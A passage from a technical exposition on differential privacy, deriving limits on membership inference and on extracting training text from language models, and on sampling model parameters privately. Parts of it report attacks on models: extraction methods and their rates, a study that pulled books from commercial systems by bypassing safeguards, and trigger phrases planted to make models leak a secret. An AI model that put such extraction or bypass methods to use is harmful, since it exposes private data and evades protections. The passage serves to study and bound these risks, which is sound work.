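TPR · (1 − FPR) ≤ e^ε · FPR · (1 − TPR)

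In other words, the odds TPR/(1 − TPR) are at most e^ε times the odds FPR/(1 − FPR). For a given false-positive rate x, the highest possible true-positive rate is therefore

e^ε · x / (1 + (e^ε − 1) · x)

The advantage is this expression minus x. It is largest where the expression's slope equals 1, which happens at x = 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1). The true-positive rate there is e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), and subtracting x leaves

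Adv ≤ (e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1) = tanh(ε/4)

This is the general limit with ε cut in half. At ε = 1 it is 0.245 instead of 0.462.

Dong, Durfee and Rogers's composition formula in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* gives the same answer. For any target ε, it gives the smallest δ for which a series of draws with bounded range satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. When the target is zero, the definition of differential privacy becomes Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ, so the smallest δ is the largest possible difference between the two probabilities. This is the total variation distance, which equals the best possible membership advantage. For one draw, the formula then reduces to (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(1 + e^(ε/2)), or tanh(ε/4), where ε is now the bound on the draw's range.

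*Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) states that the total variation is at most η exactly when every attack with false-positive rate x misses at least a fraction 1 − η − x of the members.

In the example of the hospital that announces its most common condition, an attacker wants to know whether one patient's row is A or B. The hospital announces A with probability 0.727 if the row is A and 0.497 if it is B. The attacker does best by guessing A when the hospital announces A, which gives an advantage of 0.230, a little below the limit of 0.245. If the hospital had only two conditions, with 40 and 39 patients, and changing the last row reversed those counts, the probabilities of announcing A would be 0.622 and 0.378. The advantage would then exactly equal the limit, tanh(1/4), so the limit cannot be lowered.

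Permute-and-flip, which lacks bounded range, gives the attacker an advantage of 0.315 on the original three-condition example. This exceeds the exponential mechanism's limit, although both procedures have ε = 1.

Bounded range helps much less against an attacker who makes few accusations:

| ε | Highest advantage, exponential mechanism | Highest TPR when FPR is 0.1%, exponential mechanism |
|---|---|---|
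| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.73% |
| 8 | 0.964 | 74.9% |

For ε up to 2, the true-positive rates are almost the same as for any other procedure with the same ε. The highest possible belief hardly changes either, because one outcome can still multiply the odds by nearly e^ε. But with the exponential mechanism, such strong evidence has to be rare. If the record is in the dataset, the probability of an outcome that multiplies the odds by c or more is at most

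(e^ε − c) / (e^ε − 1)

For example, an attacker who starts with a 50% belief that a record was in the training data needs a likelihood ratio of c = 7/3 to reach 70%. At ε = 1, the exponential mechanism can produce evidence this strong in at most 22% of draws, while a general procedure with the same ε can produce it in up to 75%.

The limit of tanh(ε/4) applies when ε is the number in the mechanism's own exponent, ε · u/(2Δ). It also holds when the developer safely drops the 2, as in the book poll, because the same composition paper shows that the log ratios still fit in an interval of length ε. Every purely private procedure is an exponential mechanism for some utility function, but rewriting it in the standard form can double its parameter. For example, the coin-flipping survey's log ratios are ln 3 and −ln 3, which are 2 ln 3 apart, so its parameter in the standard form is 2ε. The limit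 then becomes tanh(ε/2), which is the advantage the survey allows.

### What a nonzero δ changes

For methods such as DP-SGD, a small δ barely affects the limit on advantage. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it adds about 0.000005. It matters more for the limit on belief, because training can, in rare cases, produce a model that gives very strong evidence about membership.

Thudi and colleagues give an example using a model with a single weight. One record is always in the training set and has almost no effect on the weight, while another is included with probability 1/2 and lowers the weight by 1 when present. One step of DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4.04, which is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker answers "member" only if the final weight is below a threshold. As the threshold falls, the share of these answers that are correct approaches 100%, far above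 the 73.1% that pure differential privacy would allow. Such low weights are extremely unlikely, so the attacker almost never answers "member" at these thresholds.

*Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) describes the belief limit as holding with probability 1 − δ over the trained model, which is slightly too strong. In the one-weight example, when the second record is present, the evidence multiplies the odds by more than e in about 4.5 of every 100,000 runs, although δ is 1 in 100,000. The exponential mechanism avoids this problem if the draw is exact, because its δ is then zero.

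### What the attacker knows

Researchers state these limits for a game between a model's owner and an attacker, and the game's rules determine what the limits cover.

In the *strong-adversary game*, the attacker knows the training algorithm and every training record except one, and has two candidates for the missing record. The owner flips a coin to choose between them, trains the model and gives it to the attacker, who has to say which candidate the owner used. The two possible training sets are neighbours, so the limits follow from the definition. They hold wherever the records came from, but the starting belief p has to include anything the other records already reveal about the missing one.

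Humphries and colleagues object that this attacker is often unrealistically strong. They also object to the game's order of events, in which the coin decides which model the owner trains. In practice, the owner trains one model and the attacker then asks about a particular record.

The *independent-sample game*, from Yeom and colleagues, follows the more realistic order. The owner draws n records independently from some population and trains the model. A coin flip then decides whether the attacker receives a random record from the training set or a fresh one from the population. The attacker knows the model, the population's distribution and n, but not the other training records. The fresh record may also happen to be in the training set. If the owner excluded such records, the attacker could gain an advantage from knowing which records are common, without looking at the model.

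The same limits hold here. For each possible set of other records, the probabilities with and without the target satisfy the inequalities of differential privacy. Because the records are independent, the other records have the same distribution whether or not the target is in the training set. Averaging both sides of the inequalities over this distribution, to account for what the attacker doesn't know, therefore preserves the limits. *White-box vs Black-box* describes a continuum between these two attackers, depending on how much they know about the rest of the data.

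Thudi and colleagues use a related setting to handle attackers whose starting belief in the target's membership isn't 50%. The attacker knows a finite pool of records, and the owner includes each one in the training set independently with some probability. The proof pairs each possible training set that contains the target with the same set without the target, applies differential privacy to each pair, and adds up the results.

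This setting also suggests training on a secret random sample of the available records as a defence. Sampling lowers the attacker's initial belief that a record was included, although the released model can still multiply the odds by e², or about 7.4, at ε = 2. If the attacker knows that the owner included each record with probability 1%, that belief can rise to at most 6.9%, compared with 88.1% if the probability was 50%. However, the model learns from far fewer records.

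The definition of neighbouring datasets also has to match what the attacker is trying to learn. Add/remove adjacency fits an attacker who wants to know whether a record was present, while exchange adjacency fits one who wants to know which of two records the owner used. If exchange adjacency doubles ε from 1 to 2, the general limit on advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.76.

The averaging argument requires a person's presence in the dataset to be independent of the other records. If a patient's relatives tend to visit the same clinic, the patient's presence makes their records more likely to be there too. The attacker is then comparing groups of datasets that may differ in many records, and a guarantee for one record no longer gives the limits in the tables.

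## How far does the guarantee limit extraction of training text?

An extraction attack takes a released model and outputs text, so the definition of differential privacy limits it much as it limits membership inference. Let z be a piece of text in one training record, such as a phone number, and let S be the set of models from which the attack outputs z. Applying the definition to S gives

Pr[attack outputs z | record in] ≤ e^ε · Pr[attack outputs z | record out] + δ

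The probability on the right is the attack's baseline, which is its chance of producing the text from a model trained without the record. The guarantee limits how much including the record in training can raise that chance.

Because of the post-processing property, the same limit holds even if an attacker prompts a privately trained model a billion times. The limit does depend on the number of guesses, because an attacker who submits a million candidates has a higher baseline chance of being right even if the model was trained without the record.

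### Secrets and predictable sentences

Suppose one record contains a random ten-digit number. If the model were trained without that record, an attacker with one guess would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting the number. Training with the record at ε = 8 and δ = 0 can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, or about 2,981, which raises it to at most about 3 in 10 million. The same ε puts almost no limit on membership inference, so a guarantee can protect an unguessable secret in a record even when it is too weak to hide that the record was used.

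If a model trained on everyone else's emails would produce a stock sentence 1% of the time, the bound is 0.01 · e^ε. This exceeds 1, and so gives no limit, once ε is above about 4.6. Applying the definition to the attack's failures, as in the proof for membership inference, gives a second limit of 1 − 0.99 · e^−ε, which stays below 1 but is 99.97% at ε = 8.

The exponential mechanism's bounded range gives a lower limit. For a baseline κ, the chance of extraction is at most

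e^ε · κ / (1 + (e^ε − 1) · κ)

which is the earlier limit on the true-positive rate with κ in place of the false-positive rate. For the 1% sentence at ε = 4.6, the limit is about 50%, while the general limit is 99%.

| Target | Baseline | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 | Exponential mechanism, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit number, one guess | 1 in 10 billion | 2.7 in 10 billion | 7.4 in 10 billion | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
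| Four-digit PIN, one guess | 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.074% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Stock sentence | 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The row for the PIN also describes an attacker with a million guesses at the ten-digit number, because the baseline is the same.

A nonzero δ can matter more for extraction than for membership inference. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit for the ten-digit number at ε = 8 rises from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from δ. A developer using DP-SGD to protect such secrets needs a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

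### How researchers measure extraction

The usual test is called discoverable extraction. A researcher splits a training passage into an opening and a continuation, often 50 tokens each, gives the model the opening, and checks whether it produces the continuation. Most studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each passage gets a single yes-or-no result.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed how this test can miss memorized text. They gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the opening of a training passage. Greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of the continuation, but the correct 37th token was the second most probable, and the output never returned to the original text. Random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced all 50 tokens of the continuation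 with probability 16.2%.

They therefore defined a probabilistic version of the test. Let p_z be the probability that one attempt produces the exact continuation. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts produce it at least once with probability p or more:

1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p

An attacker needs about six attempts on average to extract the Pythia passage, and 14 for a 90% chance of success. Researchers can calculate p_z without running these attempts. They feed the model the whole passage once, read the probability of each correct token and multiply these together.

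The measured extraction rate depends heavily on the test. Greedy decoding extracted 3.07% of 10,000 Enron emails in Pythia's training data from the 12B model, while sampling could eventually produce 16.07%. But greedy decoding can also overstate what an ordinary user sees. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction approached the greedy rate of 1.3% only after more than 17 attempts.

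With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails the model had not seen. After 500,000 attempts per passage, 4.4% of the training emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails, so luck explains little of the measured extraction.

Small choices in preparing the data also affect the measured extraction rate. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, tested Pythia 12B on their own sample of 10,000 Enron emails and got a greedy rate of 4.5%. They warn that the earlier paper did not fully describe how it filtered and sampled the emails. In their sample, 6.8% of the continuations had more than a 1% chance of appearing in one attempt, and 1.4% had more than a 50% chance.

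### How much text recent models reproduce

Exact matching misses copies that differ by a comma or a space. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) treated a continuation as a near copy if it was within five token edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Adding up the probabilities of all near copies is impractical because there can be more than a trillion. Their method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the exact probabilities of the near copies it finds. This total is a lower bound on the true probability. Computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 random samples, whereas reliable estimation by sampling can take about 100,000 samples.

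They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open non-private model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

| Test | Exact copy | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates on Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed near zero.

The rates were much higher for a famous book, *The Great Gatsby*. Cooper and colleagues found 240 extractable passages in Llama 2 7B and 4,324 in Llama 2 70B, or roughly 39% of the passages they tested. The larger model could not produce 1,289 of these verbatim, but could produce them with small changes, such as a space after a dash.

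Longer copies are possible too. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, summarise two studies of books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that some models had memorized certain books so thoroughly that the books could be reconstructed almost completely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) obtained large, nearly verbatim portions of copyrighted books from commercial systems by using special prompts and bypassing safeguards. That study counted only passages too long and too close to the original to be plausibly explained by coincidence.

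Popular books appear in many training records, so a guarantee for one record may do little to protect them. But models can also memorize text that occurs only once in their training data, which is the kind of text a per-record guarantee is designed to protect. Al Sahili and colleagues tested 1,000 passages from a public extraction challenge, each of which occurs once in the training data of GPT-Neo 1.3B. Their best method made 20 attempts per passage, chose the most probable candidate as its final guess, and recovered 50.7% of the continuations exactly. Results on a challenge set don't show how much of the whole training set is extractable, but these show that deleting duplicates can't solve the problem.

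Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right, may leak less than ordinary language models. Luo and colleagues found that diffusion models reproduced substantially less personal information when given the same openings. The diffusion models reproduced more training text when they filled in fewer tokens at a time. These results are empirical and do not bound what a better attack could extract.

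### Near copies, attributes and identities

The bound at the start of this section extends easily to near copies. The attack succeeds if its output is within a chosen distance of the record, and the baseline is the chance that an output produced without the record is that close. Allowing a larger distance raises both the attack's chance of success and the baseline.

In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) proved one bound for three kinds of attack. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to produce the target record or something close to it. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn one fact about a person, such as a diagnosis. In re-identification, which they treat as singling out, the attacker tries to write a description that fits only the target record.

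The proof turns each attack into a membership test. Run the attack on the model, compare its output with the target record, and answer "member" if the attack succeeded. If the record was absent, the test answers "member" only when the attack got lucky, so its false-positive rate is at most the baseline. If the record was present, the true-positive rate is the attack's success rate. Differential privacy limits the true-positive rate for each false-positive rate, so

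success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

where f(x) is the lowest share of members that any membership test can miss at false-positive rate x. The limits on membership inference therefore carry over directly. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, for example, an attacker with a 0.1% baseline chance of guessing a patient's rare disease can succeed with probability at most 0.74%.

The largest possible increase in the attacker's chance of success, across all baselines, equals the limit on membership advantage. With the exponential mechanism at ε = 1, that limit is 24.5 percentage points.

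Using the whole curve f can give much tighter limits than a single pair of ε and δ. The US Census Bureau's state-level release of 2020 data has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard calculation from these two numbers gives a limit of more than 99 percentage points on an attacker's gain, while Kulynych and colleagues got a limit of 52 points from the release's full curve. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD to classify the sentiment of film reviews, limiting the rise in the worst-case chance of reconstruction to 15 points. Their calculation required less noise for this limit than an earlier calculation did, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

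These limits depend on choosing the baseline honestly. A developer could make a release look safe by assuming that the attacker knows very little. Kulynych and colleagues recommend using the worst case over all baselines for public model releases.

### When is the guarantee enough?

An upper bound alone doesn't show how much protection a given ε provides, because the true risk might always be much lower. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proved that the extraction bound cannot be improved in general.

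In their game, one training record consists of an opening that the attacker knows and a secret continuation. The attacker also knows the rest of the training data and how likely each possible secret is. The attacker can send any number of prompts, choose each one after seeing earlier answers, read the model's probabilities and use any decoding method. The attacker then submits a list of at most m guesses and wins if the secret is on it. The baseline κ is the highest chance of winning with a list written before seeing the model.

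For any fixed secret, the membership argument limits the attacker's chance of winning. The proof then averages over all possible secrets. A model trained without the record contains no information about the secret beyond what the attacker already knows, so a list based on that model wins with probability at most κ. A list based on the real model therefore wins with probability at most 1 − f(κ). This is at most e^ε · κ for pure differential privacy, and at most e^ε · κ + δ when δ is not zero.

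To show that the bound is tight, Che and colleagues built a procedure that reaches it. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 100, ε = 1 and the attacker has one guess. The procedure publishes the true number with probability about 1.7% and otherwise publishes a number drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The published number is correct 2.72% of the time, exactly e times the baseline of 1%. If the record is absent, the procedure always draws the number uniformly from the same range. Adding or removing the record changes no outcome's probability by more than a factor of e, so the procedure satisfies the guarantee.

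The result gives a rule for how unpredictable a secret must be. Min-entropy measures this in bits: a secret has H bits if an attacker's best single guess is right with probability 2^−H. To keep the chance of extraction at or below τ, where τ is at most one half, it is enough that

H ≥ 1.44 · ε + log₂(m/τ)

If every possible secret is equally likely, the threshold is exact, because below it some procedure with the same ε leaks more than τ. Each additional unit of ε raises the threshold by 1.44 bits.

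For one guess and a risk of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 21.5 bits at ε = 8 and 12.9 bits at ε = 2. A random ten-digit number has 33.2 bits and is safe in both cases, while a random four-digit PIN, with 13.3 bits, is safe only at ε = 2. In an experiment with ε = 1 and four guesses, the measured success rate crossed 10% at about 6.8 bits, as the formula predicts.

The theorem limits the average chance of extraction over possible secrets and training runs, so an unlucky run can leak more. It doesn't cover an attacker who watches training unless the guarantee also covers the intermediate steps. The baseline has to include everything the attacker can learn from other records. If the same phone number appears in another email, it may be easy to extract without the protected record. The theorem doesn't help estimate the baseline, which is difficult for ordinary text with many paraphrases.

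The proof of tightness uses add/remove adjacency. Under exchange adjacency, the upper bound still holds, but the exact threshold is unknown.

### Memorization and extraction can come apart

Researchers often measure memorization by how much training on a record improves the model's predictions on that record, which is called counterfactual memorization. For example, they compare the average probability of the correct next token with and without the record in training. Che and colleagues show that pure differential privacy limits the difference to tanh(ε/2) for any score between 0 and 1, the same as the general limit on membership advantage.

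A model can memorize a secret in this sense without making it extractable. Suppose the secret is 40 tokens long, and at each step the model gives probability 1/2 to the correct token and 1/2 to a random decoy. A model trained without the record might have given each correct token a probability of 1 in 50,000. The model has learned something about the secret, but it makes about 1.1 trillion sequences equally likely, and nothing in the model distinguishes the true one. An attacker with a thousand guesses has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

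Che and colleagues trained Pythia-410m on a small version with 256 paths. A test based on the model's losses separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly, but an attacker with 16 guesses recovered only one of 16 secrets, the average for random guessing.

Conversely, a model can behave normally on every part of the original document but output the secret after an unrelated trigger phrase. When Che and colleagues planted such triggers in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the trigger produced the secret in at least 98% of attempts, while the document's own opening almost never did. A test that uses only the opening would miss this leak. The document's memorization score is exactly zero in their mathematical construction, but ordinary fine-tuning left a small but measurable score.

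Record-level differential privacy rules out extracting a secret from a training record when ε is small and the secret is hard to guess. The extraction bound covers every possible prompt, including triggers nobody has thought to test, whereas low scores on memorization tests don't rule out leaks from untested prompts.

### A language model trained with the guarantee

*VaultGemma* provides the largest test so far of this guarantee in language model pretraining. With its ε of 2 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, a single guess at a random ten-digit number that appears in one training sequence has at most about an 8.5 in 10 billion chance of being right. For a sentence that an attacker would have a 1% chance of guessing from a model trained without it, the limit is 7.4%.

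The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Each 1,024-token sequence is a separate record under the guarantee, even if it is identical to another, so the guarantee is weaker for repeated text.

The team used a form of discoverable extraction to test about a million training samples and detected no memorization. The test counted a continuation as an approximate match if it was within 10% of the original by edit distance. If the samples were independent, finding no matches would put the true rate on this test below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. The most informative comparison is with the non-private Gemma 2 models, which were trained on the same data mixture and did show memorization.

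This is strong evidence that private training reduced ordinary memorization, although repeated sampling might have found matches that this test missed. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller experiments. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m with a private optimizer at values of ε from 0.05 to 16 and planted up to eight copies of each test passage. They extracted no passages from any of the private models. At the larger values of ε, the theory allows much more leakage than they observed.

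Private training greatly reduced *VaultGemma*'s quality. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, it scored 39.1, compared with 61.0 for the non-private Gemma 3 of similar size and 47.9 for GPT-2 1.5B, which dates from 2019. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the three models scored 51.8, 71.3 and 51.1 respectively. The team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Training also required very large batches, averaging about 518,000 sequences per step, to keep the noise from overwhelming the gradients.

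A common alternative is to start with a non-private model and use private training only for fine-tuning. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning records. *VaultGemma* warns that the model may already have memorized personal information during pretraining, and that private fine-tuning does not remove it.

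## Can a model's parameters be drawn by the exponential mechanism?

Bridges and colleagues propose replacing DP-SGD's many noisy steps with a single random draw of the final parameters. The privacy proof doesn't depend on how complicated the model is. However, a good draw becomes harder to guarantee as the number of parameters grows, and drawing exactly from the mechanism's distribution is usually impractical for a neural network.

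### Scoring parameters by their loss

The candidates are all the parameter settings θ in some fixed region, and the utility of a setting is minus its total loss on the private records:

u(D, θ) = −[L(θ, x₁) + … + L(θ, x_N)]

The mechanism draws one θ with probability density proportional to

exp(−ε · (summed loss) / (2Δ)) · μ(θ)

and the developer publishes it.

The developer needs a value for Δ, the most that one record can change the summed loss of any setting. Bridges and colleagues prove a simple bound for squared loss. If the model's output and the correct answer both lie between 0 and 1, so does their squared difference. Exchanging one record replaces one of these terms in the sum, so Δ ≤ 1, whether the model is a neural network or a straight line. They extend the bound to models with one output per class, but the squared errors of such a model can add up to 2, because a model that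 outputs 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one is off by 1 on both. Averaging the squared errors over the classes, or using a single output for a yes-or-no question, keeps the bound at 1.

Under add/remove adjacency, an extra record can only raise the summed loss, whatever the parameter setting, so the developer can drop the factor of 2 from the exponent, as in the book poll.

A loss with an upper limit creates a different problem when the parameter space is unlimited. Every model's weight stays above a fixed positive minimum, so the weights add up to infinity and there is no probability distribution to draw from. The developer has to confine the parameters to a fixed region or choose a base measure μ that shrinks quickly for large parameters. The regularisation penalty that ordinary training puts on large parameters can provide this shrinkage, because it doesn't depend on the records.

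Developers usually train language models to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, a loss with no upper limit. A developer could cap this loss at, say, 10 per token, but a record of 1,024 tokens adds 1,024 such terms, so Δ would still be 10,240.

A record's loss can be large without having much effect on the draw, because only the loss's variation across the region matters. If a record adds the same amount to every setting's loss, that amount cancels in the normalising sum and the draw probabilities don't change. *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the bounded-range property to derive a privacy guarantee from this. If no record's loss changes faster than G per unit of distance, and the region is R across, then drawing settings with weights exp(−ε · (summed loss)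 / (G · R)) gives ε-differential privacy under add/remove adjacency.

Another option is to limit the data. *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (2026) applies the mechanism to models that learn to turn random noise into realistic data. It first maps every record into a bounded region, then proves an upper limit on the loss from any record in that region. Replacing one record changes the total loss by at most twice that limit, which is enough for a privacy guarantee with δ = 0. The limit grows with the number of dimensions in the data.

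### A model with one parameter

Suppose a hospital wants to publish a single number θ as its estimate of the probability that a patient dies. Each record is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. If a share m of the N patients died, the summed squared loss is N · (θ − m)² plus a constant. With Δ = 1, the weights are

exp(−ε · N · (θ − m)² / 2)

This is a Gaussian curve centred on m with standard deviation 1/√(εN), cut off at 0 and 1. With 10,000 patients and ε = 1, the standard deviation is 0.01. If 12% of the patients died, the hospital will usually publish a number between 0.11 and 0.13.

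The Laplace mechanism would be much more accurate here. One patient can change m by at most 0.0001, so adding Laplace noise of about that size to m gives the same ε. The exponential mechanism's draw is less accurate because squared loss is nearly flat around its minimum. An estimate that is off by 0.01 adds only one unit to the summed loss, which is too little to make the mechanism much less likely to draw it at ε = 1. A loss that suits ordinary training can therefore be a poor utility function for a private draw.

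### Bayesian posterior sampling

Bayesian statisticians have long used almost the same formula for other reasons. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that expresses what they believe before seeing the data. They then multiply it by the probability of each record under each setting:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(ln p(x₁ | θ) + … + ln p(x_N | θ))

Sampling a model's parameters from the Bayesian posterior is the exponential mechanism with the log-probability of the data as the utility and the prior as the base measure. The factor ε/(2Δ) equals 1, so ε = 2Δ.

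*Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) shows that publishing one draw from the posterior satisfies 4B-differential privacy without any added noise if the log-probability of every record always lies between −B and B. Under that condition, exchanging one record changes the total by at most 2B, so Δ = 2B. To reach a smaller ε, the developer multiplies the log-probabilities by ε/(4B), which flattens the distribution.

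Flattening the distribution makes the estimate less precise. For well-behaved models with few parameters and plenty of data, Wang and colleagues show that the draw has 1 + 4B/ε times the variance of the best standard estimate. With B = 1 and ε = 1, the factor is 5, so the developer needs about five times as many records for the same precision. The guarantee also covers only one draw. Bayesian analysis normally uses thousands of draws to measure uncertainty, and each one adds to the privacy loss.

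### The cost of many parameters

Smith and Ullman's theorem bounds the shortfall in utility by (2Δ/ε) · (ln d + ln(1/β)) for d candidates. If a model has a billion parameters and each can take only two values, there are 2^1,000,000,000 candidates, and ln d is about 0.69 billion. At ε = 2 and Δ = 1, the factor 2Δ/ε is 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the summed loss will be within about 0.69 billion of the best candidate's.

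With squared loss, each record contributes at most 1 unit to the shortfall. For a dataset of half a billion records, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing, because its bound is larger than any model's shortfall could be. With 100 billion records, the theorem limits the shortfall to about 0.007 per record, which would be useful.

This is a worst-case bound and not a prediction. It allows for the possibility that one model is good and all the others are bad, while in a real network many different settings may work almost equally well. Tran, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *An exponential mechanism based on quadratic approximations for fine-tuning machine learning models*, state a version that takes this into account. For a shortfall of tΔ or more,

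Pr[shortfall ≥ tΔ] ≤ (volume of settings that bad / volume of settings less than half as bad) · exp(−εt/4)

If one in a million settings had a shortfall of less than 17 units, then at ε = 2 and Δ = 1 the probability of drawing a setting with a shortfall of 34 units or more would be at most 5%, however many parameters the model had. This bound depends on how common good settings are, and they can be extremely rare when a model has many parameters.

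When the loss is curved in every direction, the draw adds more loss as the number of parameters grows. In the hospital's one-parameter example, it adds about Δ/ε = 1 unit to the expected summed loss. For a quadratic loss, each further parameter adds another Δ/ε, so a billion parameters add half a billion units at ε = 2. Lin and colleagues cite a bound of twice this amount for any convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys). Parameters that barely affect the loss add much less.

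Some of this excess loss comes from requiring δ = 0. For losses with at least a minimum curvature in every direction, Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss under pure differential privacy that grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. This matches a known lower limit, so no purely private method can do much better in the worst case. If they instead scale the weights for Gaussian differential privacy, which allows rare large privacy losses, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. For 1,000 parameters the difference is roughly a factor of 1,000, although the two guarantees are not equally strong. DP-SGD's nonzero δ is therefore an advantage in large models.

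### Approximate draws

When an exact draw is impractical, developers use approximate methods, and the size of the error determines how much the guarantee weakens.

Let p_D be the correct density for dataset D and let q_D be the density from which the developer's method actually draws. Bridges and colleagues prove that if p satisfies ε-differential privacy, and the logarithms of p_D and q_D differ by at most η everywhere and on every dataset, then q satisfies (ε + 2η)-differential privacy. The proof splits the ratio for two neighbouring datasets into three parts:

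q_D / q_D′ = (q_D / p_D) · (p_D / p_D′) · (p_D′ / q_D′) ≤ e^η · e^ε · e^η

With ε = 1 and η = 0.1, the guarantee becomes 1.2. Such a small η is hard to achieve in a large model because errors can accumulate. If the method's log density is off by 0.001 for each of 10,000 parameters, and the errors add up, η is 10.

Checking the method only on the developer's own dataset is not enough. Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys, and the correct distribution puts half its probability in each, with or without a certain patient's record. The developer's sampler starts in the left valley. With the record in the data, the pass between the valleys is low and the sampler crosses it easily, so its draws almost exactly follow the correct distribution. Without the record, the pass is slightly higher and the sampler never crosses it. If the real dataset contains the record, every diagnostic on it looks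 excellent, but publishing a model from the right valley proves that the patient's record was used.

A weaker measure of error is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If this distance is at most ξ on every dataset, the draw satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ = (1 + e^ε) · ξ. The developer loses the pure guarantee, and ξ has to be very small, at most about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

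### What Markov chain samplers can guarantee

MCMC methods get closer to the target distribution as they take more steps. Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, prove that a chain that converges at a known rate on every dataset has the target's privacy guarantee, with a slightly larger δ. They also prove that if the target isn't private, a chain that converges to it must eventually stop being private. A developer therefore can't fix a badly chosen utility function by sampling only approximately from the target, because any sampler that stays private must stay some distance from it.

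Privacy can be worse partway through sampling than at the start or after convergence. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a popular sampling method, takes steps downhill on random batches of records and adds Gaussian noise to each step. It resembles DP-SGD but doesn't clip the gradients. *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (2021) gives an example from linear regression in which an exact draw from the posterior is as private as desired, but the privacy loss has no limit if the developer stops the chain partway. The paper concludes that relying on closeness to the posterior for privacy is impractical for non-convex models, which include neural networks.

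Bertazzi and colleagues prove privacy for Langevin methods on some non-convex losses, with a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps if the developer publishes only the final parameters. Their proof places severe conditions on the loss, which must consist of a bowl-shaped penalty that doesn't depend on the data and a data-dependent part whose gradient never exceeds a constant c. Because c limits the gradient over the whole dataset, adding records doesn't improve the guarantee.

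For example, with a penalty of half the squared distance from the origin, c = 0.1 and very small steps, the formula gives ε ≈ 1.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶. But the whole dataset can move the best parameter setting by at most 0.1, while each parameter's random spread is about 1, so the model would be private mainly because it had learned very little.

Other methods avoid assuming convergence. *Differentially Private Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Heikkilä, Jälkö and colleagues, 2019) accounts for the privacy loss of each step in the chain. At each step, the chain proposes a new parameter setting and accepts or rejects it based on the data. The method modifies that decision so that its privacy loss can be calculated. This works for arbitrary models, but it brings back the step-by-step accounting that a single draw was supposed to avoid.

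Lin and colleagues recovered δ = 0. They run the chain until its distribution is close enough to the correct one that every approximate draw can be paired with an exact draw within a distance w. They then add Laplace noise in proportion to w, which hides the remaining difference. If the exact draw has a guarantee of ε and the noise is large enough to protect the difference at ε′, the published parameters have a guarantee of ε + ε′. The complete method also adds some privacy loss from finding a small region to search.

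Its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of records when the loss is smooth and curved in every direction, and the curvature doesn't vary too much between directions. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty can meet these conditions, but a neural network's loss normally doesn't meet them because it has many valleys.

### A posterior that a computer can draw exactly

For some models, the posterior has a simple formula, so no chain is needed. One example is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, such as possible maps of house prices across a city. After training, its mean gives the best estimate at each point, and its covariance describes the remaining uncertainty. The values at any finite set of points follow a Gaussian distribution, which a computer can sample directly.

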